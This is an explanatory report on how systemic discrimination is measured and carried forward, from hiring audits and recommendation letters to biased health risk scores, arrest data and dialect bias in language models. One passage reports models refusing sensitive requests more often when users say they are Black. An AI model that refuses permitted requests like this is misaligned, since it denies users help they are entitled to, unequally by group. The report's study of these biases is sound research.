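A figure for systemic discrimination therefore means little unless the researcher says which decisions it covers. If the study includes only the focal node, total discrimination equals direct discrimination. If it includes every node and assumes that the groups started out the same, the whole raw gap counts as discrimination, including any part caused by something like the difference in median age that Sowell pointed out. Most studies fall between these extremes and leave out some earlier injustice. For example, a study of promotion that starts from people's first jobs doesn't count discrimination in their schooling.

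The model does not settle the moral disputes about oppression either. Suppose that women learn from childhood not to ask for a pay rise. A researcher who includes the point where women decide whether to ask will count the resulting pay gap as systemic discrimination, while one who leaves it out will not. Lisa's decision to return to work on a flexible schedule raises the same problem. The model is useful because researchers must state their choice when they apply it, and auditors of AI systems can use it in the same way.

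According to Bohren and colleagues, researchers who have applied the framework report very different mixes of direct and systemic discrimination. One team attributed two-thirds of the pay disparity by country of birth among American academics to systemic discrimination. A study of eviction filings found a large racial disparity that was probably due to direct discrimination.

### Missing evidence and missing skills

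Earlier decisions can make equally able people look different on paper. Black defendants, for example, are less likely to have a clean record than white defendants who pose the same risk of misconduct before trial. A judge who knows that this difference reflects past discrimination by the police can give the record less weight.

Discounting does not help when there is less evidence about one group. Bohren and colleagues tested this in an online labour market, where men and women had done equally well on a task. Recruiters saw the scores and chose 64% of the men but only 36% of the women. Another 501 participants then acted as hiring managers and saw a worker's score only if a recruiter had chosen that worker. Among well-qualified workers, managers hired men at a rate 24 points higher than women, and 9 of those points were systemic. Among poorly qualified workers, the total gap was only 3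 points, which could have been due to chance. Managers who saw no score could not tell strong workers from weak ones, so the best-qualified women lost the most.

Discrimination can also change what people are able to do. Workers who never get training become less productive than they would have been, and people who expect employers to reject them may see little point in learning a skill. This affects the choice of remedy, because a quota can give organisations a reason to develop people they had neglected, as well as temporarily correcting biased choices. After French chess introduced a minimum number of women per team, female players in France improved, while those elsewhere did not.

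Telling decision-makers about past discrimination may do little to change their decisions. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022), an earlier version of the research, describes an experiment in which real hiring managers rated fictitious CVs. Some Black applicants had less work experience than the white applicants, in line with the discrimination Pager had documented in entry-level hiring. The managers had just read about Pager's study and knew why the experience differed, but they still rated these applicants about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Black applicants with the same experience as white applicants were rated almost as highly. The managers apparently treated limited work experience as a reflection on the applicant, despite knowing its cause.

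### Two rounds of hiring at car companies

Bohren and colleagues designed the "iterated audit" to measure systemic discrimination in real hiring. An ordinary audit sends decision-makers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group. An iterated audit tests more than one decision and measures how the result of one affects the next. The published article and the 2024 draft both describe two such experiments, and the figures here come from the draft.

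In the first experiment, the researchers applied for entry-level jobs, mostly in sales, at five American car-parts and car-sales companies, including AutoZone and AutoNation. They sent CVs from invented high-school graduates with distinctively white or Black names. Half of these applicants had no work experience, and the rest had held one nearby job in the car trade for six months to two years.

| Applicant | White names called back | Black names called back | Gap |
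|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Among applicants looking for a first job, the callback rate was 13 points lower for Black names than for white names, after adjustment for city. A previous job raised the rate by about 14 points for Black names and 5 for white names.

Because not every callback leads to a job, the researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry. The managers estimated that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants end in an offer, compared with 71% for experienced ones, and reported no significant racial difference at this stage. The researchers also counted the openings in each area, because an applicant rejected by one employer may be able to try another, and found a median of 8.

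The racial gap in first jobs depends on how many openings people can apply for, as a rough calculation shows. With these callback and offer rates, each application gives an inexperienced applicant about a 14% chance of a job under a white name and 7% under a Black name. If the chances are independent, the gap is 7 points after one application. After eight, about 70% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants have found work, a gap of 25 points. After fifty, nearly everyone has a job. Discrimination in the first round therefore damages people's work histories most where jobs are neither very scarce nor very plentiful.

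Bohren and colleagues found that, at the median number of openings, total discrimination in the second round was nearly twice the direct discrimination, so an ordinary audit of experienced applicants would have missed about half of the total.

That share should not be applied to hiring in general, because the researchers chose companies where Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, had found an unusually large racial gap. Across all 108 large employers in that earlier study, which received more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by only 2.1 percentage points on average. (Kline and his colleagues measured what Bohren and colleagues call direct discrimination, and used "systemic" for practices with a broad impact.) The fall in the gap among experienced applicants is also less certain than the gap among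 inexperienced ones, since it is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. Because the applicants were fictitious, the researchers could not follow them from a first job to a second, and instead estimated their careers from callbacks, counts of openings and a survey.

### Letters of recommendation

The second experiment addressed why gender disparities persist in the labour market even though recent audits have found little discrimination between male and female applicants whose applications are otherwise the same. One possible explanation is that men's and women's applications differ in practice. Studies of real recommendation letters have found that referees describe men and women differently.

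Real letters of recommendation are hard to compare because the candidates also differ. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed 6,400 letters for economics and finance graduates and found that letters for candidates in macroeconomics and finance were shorter and less positive. A raw difference between men's and women's letters could therefore reflect the candidates' choice of field.

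Bohren and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a large language model identical CVs under male and female names and having it write the letters. The letters differed in ways that earlier researchers had seen in letters written by people. One letter described Jacob as "a self-driven, highly capable professional", while another described Mary as "a diligent professional with strong communication skills".

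The researchers then recruited 296 managers who were hiring in science and technology. Each manager rated four candidates and estimated each candidate's pay. Some applications paired a male name with a letter written for a man. Others paired a female name with the same kind of letter, with only the name and pronouns changed. The rest paired a female name with a letter written for a woman. The managers had an incentive to answer carefully because the researchers would use their ratings to match them with real jobseekers.

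Men with men's letters received wage estimates 21% higher than women with women's letters, and managers were also more likely to recommend them for the next stage. When women had men's letters, both differences became small and statistically insignificant, and the wage estimates were slightly higher for the women. Almost all the discrimination was therefore systemic, although only the names on the CVs distinguished the men from the women.

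It is less clear what in the letters caused the difference in ratings. The researchers scored each letter for language about ability, leadership, independence and being outstanding, which earlier studies had emphasised, but these scores explained very little of the difference. Someone who had only counted such words would probably have concluded that the letters did not matter. The experiment also does not show how large the effect is in ordinary hiring, where people write many of the letters and recruiters may barely read them.

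### Why an initial inequity does not fade

In the first hiring example, a 20-point gap in the first round became a 2-point gap in the second. If disadvantage shrank that much at every step, the effects of past injustice would soon disappear. In *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024), the economist David McMillon asks what prevents this. McMillon defines an inequity as an inequality that results from an injustice, and leaves readers to decide what counts as unjust.

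McMillon first describes a world in which inequities fade by themselves. If *x(t)* is someone's disadvantage at time *t*, then:

x(t) = δx(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1, and ε is a random shock that averages zero. If δ is 0.8, a disadvantage of one standard deviation shrinks on average to about a third of its size after five periods. In this account, systemic discrimination is anything in the surrounding system that makes inequities larger than they would otherwise be. McMillon identifies four mechanisms.

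Spillover carries an inequity from one sector to another. If unjust arrests give more Black people criminal records, and employers avoid applicants with records, then part of the inequity in policing becomes an inequity in hiring. In the equation, spillover adds a term, *b* times the inequity in records, where *b* measures how much employers care about records. McMillon proves that spillover alone makes matters worse only temporarily, because both inequities continue to fade.

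Synergy occurs when an existing inequity makes a group more vulnerable to a new shock. Families with little wealth have less to fall back on in a housing crisis, and higher rates of heart disease left Black Americans at greater risk from Covid-19. Social multipliers arise because people influence one another, as when police officers use force more readily if their colleagues do. Inequities can also reinforce themselves over time, for example when parents pass poverty on to their children. Automated systems can create similar feedback loops when their decisions shape the data they are later trained on.

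McMillon cites an estimate that the racial wealth gap in the United States would take more than 200 years to disappear even if Black and white Americans had equal conditions for building wealth from now on.

Policymakers can weaken the link between criminal records and jobs by persuading employers to care less about records. McMillon distinguishes this from Ban the Box, which only withheld the information. Policymakers can also reduce unjust arrests and convictions. A strong link then helps, because the improvement spreads from policing into hiring. Likewise, in the car-company experiment, action against discrimination in first jobs would also narrow the gap in later ones.

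McMillon assumes, but does not test, that inequities would fade without amplification. The basic model also leaves out injustice that keeps entering the system from outside, although McMillon notes that a constant term could represent it. This omission matters in the labour market, where new school-leavers and graduates look for work each year. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to American employers advertising jobs for new graduates. For management jobs, callback rates for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 28% to 43% lower than for matched white men. If employers keep treating each new cohort this way, the gap in experience will persist even if nothing amplifies it.

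## How records and prediction targets carry disadvantage into a score

The employers in these hiring experiments judged applicants on CVs and letters that earlier decisions had already shaped. In many institutions, such judgements now start from a risk score, a number used to rank people by how likely they are to, for example, develop an expensive illness, miss a loan payment or be arrested. To build one, developers take records that institutions already hold, then choose a prediction target (the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict) and the variables the model may use. Whoever uses the score then sets a cut-off to decide who gets help, who is refused or who the police visit. Disadvantage can enter at any of these points, even if nobody gives the model a person's race, sex or class.

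### Gaps in the records

An undiagnosed condition does not appear in a patient's file. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes missing diagnoses in some groups' medical data to substandard care and barriers to getting any care. Class matters as well as race. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes a study by Juhn and colleagues of models that predict asthma in children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off ones. The error rate for the poorest quarter was 1.35 times that for better-off children, and the missing records explained part of the difference.

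### Spending as a measure of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

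Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target. They examined records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its target was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

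The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only spending would have found almost nothing wrong, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity as a measure. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

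This was because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it could not explain the difference, and Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other research for possible causes. These included institutional barriers, such as poor transport or jobs that leave no time for appointments, and interpersonal ones, such as doctors' beliefs about how well Black patients tolerate pain. In one trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. Obermeyer's team did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

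They then trained three models the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
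| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The group accounted for somewhat less of the total spending but more of the illness, which is a reasonable trade-off for a programme that manages illness.

The paper's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients among those selected, comes from a different calculation. The researchers started with the patients the original algorithm had placed above the 97th percentile, then replaced healthier white patients above that cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure measures how far the original selection was from treating equally ill patients alike. It does not forecast the result of retraining the model on a new target.

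Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking the same number of patients from each score band at random would have made the figure 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%, and picking those with the worst predicted health overall, regardless of score, would have raised it to 29.2%.

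### After the 2019 study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, and told it to stop using the tool or rebut the findings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company welcomed the study's confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost" and added that the score was only one of the things doctors should consider. The model did predict cost well, but that did not answer the criticism,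 and the enrolment figures give little support to the claim that the score was only one consideration.

Predictive models have since become more common in American hospitals, and so have checks for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of the hospitals in a 2024 survey used such models. Of those hospitals, 74% had checked at least some models for bias, and 57% had checked most or all of them, up from 44% a year earlier. The value of a check depends on what it compares, and one that compared predicted with actual spending would have missed the bias in the 2019 algorithm.

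A different target does not guarantee equal treatment either. UC Davis Health in California built a model to predict hospital admissions and emergency visits, and a team there checked it for bias. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 114,311 patients. Relative to actual hospitalisations, the model gave Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients lower probabilities of hospitalisation than white patients. It did the same to people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Even a count of chronic conditions can miss illness, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to get a diagnosis.

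In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the effects of the cost target by race and sex, using synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had generated from the original records. They trained one model on cost and another on the number of chronic conditions, then converted the cost model's output into a prediction of illness. Both models underestimated Black patients' illness relative to white patients', but the gap was 0.13 conditions per patient with the health target, 0.47 smaller than with the cost target. The cost model also overestimated women's illness relative to men's, by 0.73 conditions. A single target can therefore rank one disadvantaged group too low and another too high. The researchers compared race and sex separately, so where Black women rank is unclear from these results.

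Cost is still the right target for some purposes, such as forecasting what a payer will spend next year. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, adjusts its payments for more than 65 million people according to how much their care is likely to cost. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, developed a model to forecast those costs more accurately. The care-management programmes went wrong because they used cost as a measure of illness.

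### Why removing race does not remove the pattern

The 2019 algorithm did not use race, yet it ranked Black patients too low. A model that isn't given a protected attribute can still learn patterns associated with that attribute from proxies, which are variables correlated with it.

Suppose a city has 500 people in group A and 500 in group B, all equally ill. Hospitals spend $10,000 a year on each member of A and $6,000 on each member of B, who have worse access to care. The north of the city has 400 members of A and 100 of B, and the south has the reverse. If a model's only input is where people live, its best prediction of spending is $9,200 for everyone in the north and $6,800 for everyone in the south. The average prediction is then $8,720 for A and $7,280 for B. Removing the group label reduces the gap in predicted spending from $4,000 to $1,440.

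The cut-off can widen the disparity further. If a health programme gives its 500 places to the people with the highest predicted spending, all of them go to people in the north, 400 from A and 100 from B, although the two groups are equally ill. The programme also turns away the 100 members of A who live in the south, because a proxy such as region affects everyone who shares it, whatever their group.

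Additional variables make a person's group easier to infer. Suppose each group also splits between two clinics in the same proportions as it does between the neighbourhoods, and that within each group, choice of clinic doesn't depend on address. Of the people who live in the north and use the clinic that most of A uses, 94% belong to A. A commercial model may have more than a hundred such clues.

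Putting the group label back would make things worse here, since the model would then predict the full $4,000 gap. A model that predicted illness would give both groups the same score, with or without their addresses. In this example, an address helps predict spending but not illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care-management case to examine which inputs to use when the target is biased.

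Including race in a model can also be a problem. Doctors in the United Kingdom estimated kidney function with formulas that corrected for ethnicity. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* explains that critics questioned the correction because it could change which Black patients qualified for specialist care or a transplant. Whether a model includes race is therefore a poor guide to whether it treats racial groups fairly.

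Removing every proxy is rarely practical. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a parole tool that ignores ethnicity but counts previous offences. That count may reflect racial bias in policing, and plea bargaining can distort it too. If developers discard all data affected by bias, they may have none left.

### Arrest records and what they measure

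Some records are wrong, as when a clerk enters a conviction under another person's name. Arrest records are usually correct about the arrest, but courts and police forces use them to estimate offending, and the relationship between arrests and offending depends on where the police look.

In each of two hypothetical neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, 100 people commit the same offence in a year. Police patrol one heavily and catch 30 offenders there, but catch only 10 in the other. A model that predicts arrests will correctly give residents of the first neighbourhood three times the risk of arrest, although they offend no more often. Better data on offending would remove this gap.

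Suppose the police catch one in five offenders in every neighbourhood. In one neighbourhood 150 people offend, because discrimination has left it with few jobs, while 100 offend in another. The police make 30 arrests in the first and 20 in the second. The arrest records accurately reflect a difference in offending caused by discrimination, so better data would not change the gap.

Actual arrest data probably contain both problems. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases American crime data against Black people. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) cites work by Fogliato and colleagues, who doubt that arrest is a good stand-in for offending, because its validity differs by race. The remedy from the health-care case is also harder to apply to arrest data. As *Bridging Prediction and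 Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, health systems could measure medical need in more detail but often do not, whereas nobody can observe all the crimes people commit.

### A camera and a crime forecast

Even if data on offending were perfect, we would still have to decide how to use evidence that accurately reflects injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two imaginary policing systems. One forecasts crime from historical data and sends extra patrols to the areas with the most past crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. Both systems send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and searches. The three philosophers nevertheless say the forecasting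 system seems less fair.

They argue that a difference in error rates cannot explain why the forecast seems worse than the cameras. Even if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, so that both systems produced the same rate of false alarms, the forecast would still seem worse. Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice cannot explain the difference either. On her view, it is troubling to rely on evidence that reflects an earlier wrong, because doing so can add to that wrong. Segregation and poor schools helped cause the crimes that the cameras record, so her objection applies to both systems.

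Loi and colleagues propose a test that evidence passes if it would still help to establish the outcome in a similar world without the relevant injustice. To apply the test, one identifies the mechanism that makes the evidence informative and decides whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, one considers whether the evidence would still be linked to the outcome without it.

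A camera passes because it would record an assault in any society. The forecast relies on a longer chain, in which redlining led to segregation, disinvestment, underfunded schools, scarce jobs, concentrated poverty and finally more crime. Loi and colleagues argue that without the early links, crime would be spread more evenly and its past locations would predict future crime poorly. They accept that some places would attract crime anyway, since busy stations draw pickpockets and nightlife districts draw fights. A forecast based on those patterns passes, as does one that responds to a series of break-ins on a single block.

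These exceptions make the test harder to apply than the opening contrast suggests, because a real forecasting system uses all these patterns together. Loi and colleagues say the historical data fail the test because their value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. By that standard, data from a busy station might fail too, if poverty drives some of the pickpockets. It seems more sensible to treat dependence on injustice as a matter of degree. Critics may also object that nobody knows what a just society would look like, but Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough. They say we can be fairly sure that eyewitnesses would still be useful there, while a postcode would probably no longer predict whether someone repays a loan. It is less clear whether criminal records would still be predictive. They might lose their predictive value if discriminatory policing and poverty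 disappeared, but some violent people would presumably remain violent.

A more serious limit of the test is that it identifies only evidence that is informative because of injustice, and misses evidence that injustice has made misleading. In the care-management algorithm, spending was poor evidence of need because Black patients received too little care. With equal access to care, spending would be better evidence, so it passes the test even though its use caused the harm. A developer therefore still has to compare the target with what users want to know. A camera system could likewise pass while its software misidentified Black suspects more often than white ones.

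### The objection that a score only reports a disparity

Defenders of a score that is accurate and measures the right thing can say that it merely reflects a disparity that other institutions created. Loi and colleagues attribute this view to conservatives, who would say that both policing systems send officers where violent crime happens. By some estimates, the rate of violent crime in Black neighbourhoods is on average five times that in white ones. Changing the forecast would not reduce that crime, and residents who fear crime may want the patrols.

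UnitedHealth defended its algorithm in a similar way, but the defence failed because the score accurately predicted the wrong quantity. The objection is stronger when the score predicts the right quantity. Such a score need not add any direct discrimination, and distorting it would leave the original injustice in place. But decisions based on the score have effects of their own. An employer who relies on an accurate score can pass on a disadvantage, just as one who relies on an accurate CV can. In policing, extra patrols may also lead police to record more crime, which then seems to justify the patrols.

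A city can also respond to an accurate prediction in different ways. If crime is likely in a neighbourhood, the city can send more patrols, or it can improve the street lighting and pay for mediation between residents. When evidence fails their test, Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about punitive uses but think the failure strengthens the case for supportive ones. They acknowledge that support may reduce crime less than policing does.

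Two of their medical examples show that the right remedy for a disparity depends on its cause. In one, a model predicts that a scarce drug will do less for poor patients because they miss follow-up appointments or have nowhere to store it. The prediction may be accurate, but a hospital can make it false by providing transport and help with housing. In the other, the drug works less well in people with diabetes, which is more common in disadvantaged communities partly because of unequal access to good food and preventive care. Extra support during treatment will not change how the drug works in their bodies, so that unequal access has to be addressed before they fall ill.

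## How language models reproduce group hierarchies in text and judgement

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the information scholar Safiya Noble described how pornography filled much of the first page of Google results for "black girls" around 2011. Google had changed the results by the following year. Noble also discussed image searches for work hairstyles, where "unprofessional" brought up mainly Black women and "professional" mainly white women. She argued that such results reflected advertisers' interests and society's prejudices, while users took them for neutral information.

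The hairstyle results are a simple case of what Young calls cultural imperialism. White women's hair set the standard for looking professional, and Black women's hair was treated as a departure from it. A search engine ranks pages and pictures that already exist, but a large language model generates new text, so it can apply the same standards to a person nobody has written about before.

### How a model learns associations

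A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Suppose the collection contains the phrase "the surgeon said that" 100 times, followed by "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times. The best prediction gives "he" a probability of 80%, so the model learns to associate surgeons with men without anyone programming it to. If the software then always writes the most likely word, it will follow this phrase with "he" every time, which makes its output more lopsided than the text it learned from.

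Developers also choose which text to include. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite evidence that automatic quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. This dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

In a later stage, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings. This training with human feedback works best on faults that a rater can see, such as an insult to Black people. A rater can't tell from a single answer that a model judges one group's writing slightly more harshly than another's, because the difference only shows up across many comparisons. Haq and Saldías also cite a finding that the predicted ratings tend to be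 lower for African American English, so this training can even add to the problem.

Researchers distinguish overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, from covert bias, which appears when the prompt contains only a cue to the group, such as dialect.

Language models can produce both the invisibility and the conspicuousness that Young described. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives an example of the invisibility. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that models could recognise features of the dialect but overwhelmingly replied in mainstream American English. Many users may want models to reply this way, and an imitation of the dialect could sound like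 mockery. The conspicuousness appears when a model has to judge the writer.

### Matched texts in two dialects

The best-known experiments on this are by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, research that later appeared in *Nature*. They adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different languages or dialects. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English translation of each, put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. A second set of tweets was not matched in meaning, because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different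 things.

The score for an adjective *x* compares the two probabilities:

q(x) = average of log [ p(x | African American English text) / p(x | standard English text) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6% after one text and 0.5% after its translation, the ratio is 1.2 and the score is about 0.18. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference.

The team tested 12 versions of five models, the most recent being GPT-4. The adjectives came from surveys of American stereotypes between 1933 and 2012. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4 linked them most strongly with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt used the dialect without naming the group, the top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the covert associations most resembled the stereotypes of 1933 and were more negative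 than those in any of the surveys.

The models also matched writers to occupations. Cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest links to African American English, and psychologist, professor and economist had some of the weakest. The strength of the link accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the occupations' prestige. The models also judged two imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. A general aversion to dialects or to nonstandard spelling and grammar could not adequately explain the pattern.

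Training on human feedback seemed to reduce only overt bias. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which did not have this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For African American English, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The models may also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback. Larger models also showed less overt bias than smaller ones, but more covert bias. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because developers recognise open racism and remove it from training data and answers, but miss subtler material, such as parodies of Black speech.

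### Dialect in newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the writer seemed hireable. One experiment changed only the name in a biography, and the other changed only the dialect of a text.

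All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. But when the same self-introduction was in African American English, all 19 called the writer hireable less often, by an average of 30 points. The gap was 77 points when the models judged whether the text sounded professional. Part of that gap may accurately reflect convention, since many employers would call the dialect unprofessional. But a convention that makes one group's ordinary speech unprofessional is what Young had in mind, and a screening tool that applies it turns it into an institutional barrier. The dialect experiment used only 15 introductions and 20 messages, which the researcher wrote by inserting typical features of the dialect, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary writing.

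In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Hofmann's work with 15 pairs of sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether each writer was a janitor or a software engineer. It chose janitor for 14 of the 15 writers of African American English, but split 8 to 7 on the standard versions. Two other models showed little or no difference on this question.

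Measured dialect bias also depends on how a test presents the texts. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the tweets from Hofmann's matched set on 12 traits. The models rated African American English as less articulate and less sophisticated when rating each text alone. Rating both versions together generally widened the gaps, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by 52%. This result is worrying because employers compare applicants, but employers rarely receive the same message in two dialects with nothing else to distinguish the writers.

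Naming a group does not always reduce bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, such as Bavarian, and on standard German translations. The models steered dialect writers towards jobs that need less education, such as farm work rather than psychiatry. The bias was stronger when the prompt simply described someone as writing in dialect. Kondapally's team also found that labelling the dialect often increased bias. A plausible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

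A model's caution can also disadvantage Black users. In an experiment with two smaller models, Haq and Saldías found that the models refused requests on sensitive topics more often when users said they were Black. When the requests were instead written in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative in tone.

These effects vary widely in size. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on sentences from imagined tenants, neighbours and roommates in four varieties of English. On average, negative adjectives became about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard American English, and 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. But swapping "the person who likes red" for "the person who likes blue" produced shifts only modestly smaller than these. The pattern of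 adjectives is more informative. "Foreign" became more than twice as probable for a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin, whereas standard Nigerian English attracted fewer negative adjectives than standard American English. This suggests that a variety's prestige matters as well as its speakers' race or nationality.

The models also predicted text in the two stigmatised varieties least well, which is consistent with the shortage of such text in training data. The correlation between prediction difficulty and negative adjectives was 0.92, but it is based on only four varieties.

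### Names on résumés

Tests that change only the name on a résumé give much less consistent results. The largest recent one, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), copied the method of Kline and colleagues' field experiment. Fourteen models each decided whether to call back the applicants in 24,024 pairs, in which one applicant had a distinctively Black name, the other had a distinctively white name, and everything else was the same.

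Across 24,024 pairs of applicants, GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443, and treated both applicants alike in the other 94%. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is about the same as the average among the human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, though two of those results could be due to chance because so many tests were run. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender.

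Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in training after 2023, but they did not test this, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. Favouring women or Black applicants over others with identical qualifications is also direct discrimination.

Other tests gave conflicting results. In *FAIRE* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B marked down résumés with signs of Asian or Black identity, while GPT-4o favoured those with signs of Asian identity. Gao's team found no racial gap in the same Llama model. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or caste surname in four models that assessed 210 résumés.

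The results conflict partly because researchers signal group membership in different ways. *FAIRE* changed activities as well as names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) lists cues that remain in an anonymised résumé, such as captaining a rugby team, speaking Tamil or volunteering at a temple. A name can also suggest a person's class. According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the choice of cue can change the conclusion.

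Whether a test detects bias also depends on the form of the answer. If a model scores one group a point lower and the cut-off is 70, a yes-or-no test will detect this only among applicants who would otherwise score between 70 and 71, so a test with mostly strong applicants may find nothing. Roy and colleagues found that when models choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés can change the choice. Wording elsewhere in the prompt also affects ratings. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the average rating of Black candidates fell from 8.45 to 6.25 when a job advertisement used coded exclusionary language instead of inclusive language, a larger drop than for Hispanic or Asian candidates.

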